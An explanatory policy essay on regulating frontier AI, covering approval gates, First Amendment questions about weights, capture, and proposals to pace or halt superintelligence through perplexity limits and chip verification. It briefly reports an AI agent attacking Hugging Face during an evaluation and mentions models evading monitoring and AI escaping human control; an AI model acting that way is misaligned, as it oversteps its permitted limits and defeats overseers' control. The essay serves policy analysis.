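Suppose a new model would help attackers do 10 units of damage a month for two years, or 240 in total. If the government refuses it and an equally dangerous open model appears after three months, the refusal prevents only 30 units. But suppose software companies use those three months to fix enough flaws to halve the later damage. The total then falls to 105 units, so the refusal prevents 135. To find the flaws in time, the companies would probably need to use the refused model themselves. Refusing public access but making an exception for defenders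 could therefore do more good than refusing all access.

### Where the gate should stand

An agency could require approval before a developer trains a model, uses it internally, offers it to the public or publishes its weights. Requiring approval at any one of these points would miss some dangers.

An approval requirement could stop a developer from creating a dangerous model only if it applied before training. The agency could then also require protection against theft from the start. But it would have no model to test, so it would have to rely on the developer's forecast, and the model might turn out to be much more or less capable than expected. The agency would therefore refuse some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones. It could also miss a model that became dangerous through later fine-tuning or new tools.

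By the time a developer wants to use a model internally, the agency can test the finished system. Approval at this stage would cover models that write a company's code or help design their successors, which an agency might otherwise never hear about. However, the boundary between testing and use is hard to enforce. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so an approval requirement that applied only after testing would have come too late. The agency would also need rules for the tests themselves, perhaps requiring developers to cut the model off from the internet.

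Requiring approval before the public can use a model is the closest option to drug approval. It leaves the company free to experiment and gives the agency a complete product to examine. But it doesn't cover theft or anything the company does with the model in private, and the developer has a strong commercial reason to hurry the agency. A delay also extends the time when only people inside the company can use the model, which could concentrate power in the company.

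Requiring approval before a model's weights are published would place the decision at the last moment when a refusal can keep the model out of circulation. The agency could ask whether users could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and it could learn from months of hosted use before it decided. But this requirement would do nothing about harm from hosted models, and developers abroad could publish without the agency's approval. American researchers and small companies that rely on open models would bear much of the burden.

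An agency can require approval at more than one gate, as Salvador proposes for training and again for deployment. A second gate catches some of what the first misses, but each adds delay and another decision that the agency can get wrong. If it wrongly refused 10 percent of safe models at each of four gates, and the mistakes were independent, only about 66 percent of safe models would get through all four. To justify the added delay and errors, the agency would have to check for different dangers at the later gates, such as theft before training and the removal of safeguards before publication.

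### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, a company refused approval could argue that the government had violated its freedom of speech. The First Amendment covers books and films, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether it covers a model's weights or answers. If it does, a law that targets speech because of its content must usually pass *strict scrutiny*, which means the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. Under the looser test of *intermediate scrutiny*, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it doesn't have to use the least restrictive method available.

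People write source code partly to explain ideas to each other, and some courts have treated it as speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are different because they function mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay about California's SB 1047, points out that no person writes the weights or can read them. Another Lawfare essay disagrees, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" and receive strict scrutiny protection.

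A model's answers raise a separate question. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a chatbot produces text. The model has no constitutional rights, and neither its developer nor its user chose the message. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) starts instead from the reader, who has a right to encounter ideas whether or not a person wrote them. The first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to call a chatbot's output speech at that stage, and the case settled, as Lyons (2026) recounts in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*

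TechFreedom's argument is persuasive about a law that stopped chatbots from criticising the government, but less so about one that kept a model off the market because it could design a biological weapon. Lawfare's essay on SB 1047 argues that a safety law of that second kind would be constitutional even if no developer could yet pass the test. The essay compares it to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is lawful even though protesters can't burn effigies while it lasts. But it says a court would probably strike down a standard that officials had deliberately made impossible to meet, or a policy of rejecting safety certificates unread.

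### Permission before publication

American courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, which stops speech before it reaches anyone. Requiring a licence to publish a model's weights could count as one. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required a state board to approve every film before a cinema could show it. The Court held that such a board must decide quickly, that a court must be able to rule promptly on any refusal, and that the board must bear the burden of proof. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence merely because they dislike the applicant. Permits that don't depend on content, such as those for events in a park, need fewer safeguards.

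Medicines approval lacks the most important of these safeguards, because a company has to prove its case and wait for the FDA to decide. If courts treated weights as speech, Congress might have to write something more like the 1938 drug law, under which a medicine could go on sale unless the FDA objected in time. The regulator would then have to show that a model was dangerous. Tests of frontier models often give ambiguous results, so this shift in the burden of proof would allow many releases that a law modeled on current medicines approval would stop.

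Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Clear standards and quick access to a court are easy safeguards against a legal challenge, and they would be good policy anyway. Shifting the burden of proof to the agency is a much larger concession, and Congress may prefer to defend the stricter rule in court. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, likewise expects the Constitution to constrain a licensing law without ruling it out.

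Courts have occasionally allowed a prior restraint when the danger seemed extreme. In 1979 a federal judge ordered *The Progressive*, an American magazine, not to publish an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, which made the order pointless, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. An order against publishing a model's weights would also be pointless if another developer had already released an equivalent model.

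### Authority from Congress

An agency also needs a statute that gives it the power to refuse. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him impose tariffs (Barbero and Dixon, 2026, *Lessons From Justices' Split On Major Questions Doctrine*). Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political importance. The justices disagreed about the doctrine's role in the case, and Del Terzo thinks its future is far from settled (2026, *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*).

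A permanent approval system for frontier models would be a power of that kind. Commerce could argue that it already has authority over exports, the basis for its June order. But a rule that made Americans wait for permission to use an American model would require a much broader reading of "export" than an order about foreign nationals. The tariff case doesn't settle the matter, because it was about a different statute, but it suggests that a judge may be skeptical of a broad reading of a general word.

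Open-weight models are an even harder case, because export rules mostly exclude published technology. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that several of the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. A statute would remove most doubts about authority but not the free speech objection, since Congress can't override the First Amendment.

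### Capture and political abuse

*Regulatory capture* happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. An AI agency would be vulnerable because a few developers hold most of the expertise and much of the evidence. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which is a warning for any system modelled on aviation. Even an honest agency can favour large companies, because they can more easily afford the tests. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new drug to market, and fear that strict requirements would act as a partial ban on smaller developers.

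This problem is hard to avoid, because Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works partly because an industry has only a few firms, which are easier to watch. The same concentration makes regulatory capture more likely. An agency could charge small developers less and run some of the tests itself, but it couldn't safely exempt a model just because its developer was small.

Companies already disagree about the rules in ways that match their interests. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models, which Masnick (2026) describes on the technology blog Techdirt. OpenAI and Google signed it after people noticed their absence. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Masnick accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while supporting restrictions on everything that makes such models useful. Nvidia also has an interest, because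 it sells the chips that open models run on. An agency that heard only from these companies would not hear from the people a dangerous model might harm.

Political abuse is a different danger, in which officials use the agency against companies instead of serving them. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. An official who could refuse a model for any reason could make approval depend on how the model answers questions about the president. A developer might then change those answers without being ordered to.

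Published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and quick court review would make both kinds of abuse harder. Limits on what the agency may consider would also help, such as a rule that it can refuse a model for helping with weapons but not for the political slant of its answers. Agency staff could also have to wait before taking a job with a developer. None of this would stop a president from appointing a loyal administrator, but it would give the company and the public something specific to challenge.

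The agency would have to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. Like an examination board, it could publish the syllabus and the pass mark in advance and keep the questions confidential until after the exam. It could also publish its approvals and refusals with the dangerous details removed. Researchers could then check whether the agency treated similar models alike, which they can't do under the government's current framework.

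## What would refusing a whole class of AI involve?

An approval agency judges models one at a time, so developers can keep building more capable ones as long as each passes. Some people want to refuse a whole class of AI before anyone has built it, as many countries did with heritable genome editing. To do that, they would have to define the class, find a way to tell whether anyone is building it, and decide what would end the refusal.

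### From a six-month pause to a moving limit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules.

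No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July. At a summit in Britain that November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but they promised only to cooperate on the risks.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence with no time limit, to be lifted only once there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition.

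Other proposals give that job to governments. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argues for hard limits on the computing power anyone may use to train and run neural networks. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would have countries prohibit superintelligence for at least 20 years, under international oversight, while they build institutions that could control it.

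The newest proposal comes from OpenAI, which is itself trying to build very capable AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that wants what people want, if it were far beyond human understanding.

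| Proposal | What it would refuse | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if they didn't stop | The passing of at least six months |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Unspecified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| *A Narrow Path* | Developing superintelligence | Governments, with international oversight | At least 20 years, and institutions able to control it |
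| November 2026 proposal | AI too far above human ability | Laboratories, by agreement | Each limit moves once laboratories show adequate safeguards |

Suppose researchers will need four years to learn how to control a superintelligent system, though nobody knows this in advance. A six-month pause would be too short and a 20-year ban too long. A refusal that lasts until a scientific test is met could in principle end at the right time. Public consent is a separate condition, because people might reject even a safe superintelligence if they expected it to take their jobs or put too much power in a few hands.

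A limit that moves as safeguards improve would let people use better AI during those four years instead of waiting for all of it. But each decision would be about one more small step, so the laboratories could build superintelligence without anyone having decided whether they should. A moving limit makes refusal possible only if it can stay where it is after developers have offered every safeguard they have. Altman and Brockman accept this in principle, since they say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but they don't say who would tell a laboratory that its safeguards weren't good enough.

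OpenAI doesn't want to rely on voluntary agreement alone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says the company supports mandatory national safety requirements and international standards on when development should slow or stop. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

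### Which systems belong to the class?

The 2025 statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. An inspector would struggle to apply this definition. A system that was better than anyone at hacking and biology but mediocre at running a business would fall outside it, and might be more dangerous than one that qualified. Nobody could be sure that a system qualified until it had been built, which is too late for a ban on building it.

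A workable ban therefore needs a measure that can be taken earlier. Computing power is the usual choice because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, but the same amount produces a more capable model every year. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a different measure that reflects better training methods as well as more computing power.

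*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that came next. For example, a tester could give two models the first word of the sentence "The bridge is closed today", treating each word as one token.

| Actual next word | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
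|---|---|---|
| bridge | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| is | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| closed | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| today | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All four multiplied | 1/256 | 1/64 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2.8 |

The perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. For model A, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 1/256, or 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Model B predicts better and has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which is 1.39 for A and 1.04 for B, and call it log-perplexity or loss.

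*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the probability the models typically gave the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47 percent. The company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Laboratories could agree, for example, not to go below 0.70 until they had reached a stated milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

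Large differences in ability can therefore correspond to small differences in the score, so the laboratories would have to measure it in exactly the same way. This is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 72, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their losses per token are 0.72 and 0.90, so a minimum of 0.80 would stop the first model and allow the second. Measuring loss per character would fix this particular problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

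A perplexity score also doesn't show what a model can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Without such predictions, nobody can be confident that a score of 0.70 is low enough for a model to be useful but high enough for it to be safe.

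### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. All three follow from how developers train a model. In *pretraining*, the only stage that perplexity measures, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In *reinforcement learning*, it practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for good results.

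The measure therefore misses any progress that comes from the second stage. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

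Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat. To stay within the limit, a developer would need its model to look worse at prediction than it was, and Kaplan argues that changes in training could do this with almost no drawback. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give any token containing that letter a probability of zero, and a single zero makes the product of the probabilities zero and the perplexity infinite, though the model might be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. If a company changed its training objective for good technical reasons and its model's perplexity got worse, even an honest auditor might not know whether to call it cheating.

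Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where its models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz points out that its pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of its progress in that period came from the later stages of training. A limit on pretraining at about GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would restrict much more today.

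In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much AI progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially if companies put all their effort into the methods still allowed.

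Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's proposal allows for this, since it would base limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as it stands, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates. They think slowing pretraining would be useful even if other progress continued, and that extending a working standard would be easier than creating one.

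### Will rivals stop?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development but opposes halting it. He argued in September that safety work needs time to catch up with capabilities (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that the question has always been how to build AI as well as whether to, because the size of the risk depends on how people build it.

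Yet Amodei also wants legislation with speed limits that would prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people in charge. That would refuse a whole class of activity, though a narrower one than the 2025 statement covers. So he disagrees with supporters of a prohibition partly about which activities to prohibit.

Whether rivals would keep to a halt depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. Suppose two governments each value winning the race to superintelligence at 100, losing it at −100, and an uncontrolled superintelligence at −1,000. If both halt, each gets zero. If the chance of losing control is 30 percent whenever anyone races, racing alone is worth 70 − 300, or −230, so neither government gains by breaking a halt that the other keeps. At 5 percent, racing alone is worth 95 − 50, or 45, so both would be tempted to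 cheat. Racing alone is better than halting only if the chance of losing control is below about 9 percent.

Even at 30 percent, a government that expects its rival to race does slightly better by racing too, because it loses 300 on average, compared with 370 if it halts. Both governments would prefer a mutual halt, but each needs good evidence that the other has stopped. A treaty could be written to take effect only once the United States and China have both joined, so that neither has to stop first.

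The leaders of American companies now say similar things, but none of these companies has stopped. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he signed a July 2026 open letter asking the US government to pace AI. Karpf doubts that the industry should police its own pace at all. A limit that fixes every company's position benefits the leader most, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

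### What chips and data centres can show

Governments could check compliance with a halt on very large training runs, despite critics' objection that nobody could. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take 100 days on about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at an average of 40 percent of their top speed. The chips, cooling and other equipment would draw roughly 40 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and power companies know who buys the electricity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so governments could count many of them as they leave the factory.

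Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would later hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would rerun parts of that training to check whether it produced the snapshots. They could catch a hidden training run without watching every chip all the time, but the chips would first need suitable hardware or software.

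Smaller operations are harder to find but slower. A secret group with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to finish the same training run. But training methods improve, and if the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, then after three years about 1,100 chips could reach the same ability in 100 days. A halt enforced only through chips would therefore become harder to verify each year. Limiting progress in training methods, which Larsen and colleagues favour mainly to stop unused advances from building up, would slow this down. But that limit would be much harder to enforce, because a new method can start as an idea in one researcher's head.

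Reinforcement learning is also harder to spot than pretraining, because much of it consists of a model producing answers, which from outside looks like ordinary customer use. The limit that inspectors could most easily check therefore doesn't cover the kind of training that worries Kaplan most. A perplexity limit would also be hard to verify from outside, since auditors would need to test the model itself and examine its training data.

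### Lost benefits and a ban without end

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a 20-year prohibition could lead to many preventable deaths. But a ban on superintelligence would leave today's models in use, and Aguirre argued in 2023 that people could get enormous benefit from AI that they understand and control. The disagreement is about how much of the benefit requires a superhuman system. If specialised models can find most of the cures, a prohibition would do relatively little harm. Nobody knows whether they can, and the harm grows the longer the ban lasts.

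A ban could also stay in force after the reasons for it had gone. The 2025 statement doesn't define "broad scientific consensus", and AI researchers might never reach it, since they disagree about how dangerous the technology is even today. Legislators could reduce this problem by naming the body that judges the evidence, listing the tests a system must pass, and requiring a vote every few years. Governments could also repeal an unnecessary ban, but they might be unable to undo a release. Repeal would still come too late for people who had died waiting for a cure.

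Lifting a halt risks a sudden jump in AI capabilities. During the halt, researchers may keep finding better methods that they aren't allowed to use, which Larsen and colleagues call an *overhang*. When the halt ended, or if one company broke it, capabilities could rise as much in a few months as they otherwise would have in years. Larsen and colleagues think a halt is still worthwhile unless the harm from that jump outweighs the benefit of the time gained. Lifting restrictions gradually would make the jump smaller.

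### What the public supports

Most people in American and British polls favour restrictions, though the share depends on the question. In April 2023, YouGov told Americans about the open letter and asked whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Across versions of the question, 58 to 61 percent supported it and 19 to 23 percent opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51 percent in favour and 25 percent against in its own survey that year.

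For the 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The 64 percent includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superintelligence once it met that condition. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition, and "until proven safe" is hard to disagree with when the question doesn't mention the downsides of waiting.

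In a 2025 Axios Harris poll that did mention a drawback, 77 percent of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. But the question was about speed, and people who want companies to be careful may not want governments to forbid anything.

In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, which wants to prohibit the development of AI smarter than humans. Sixty percent favoured outlawing it, but 87 percent supported a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release, similar to the rule for medicines.
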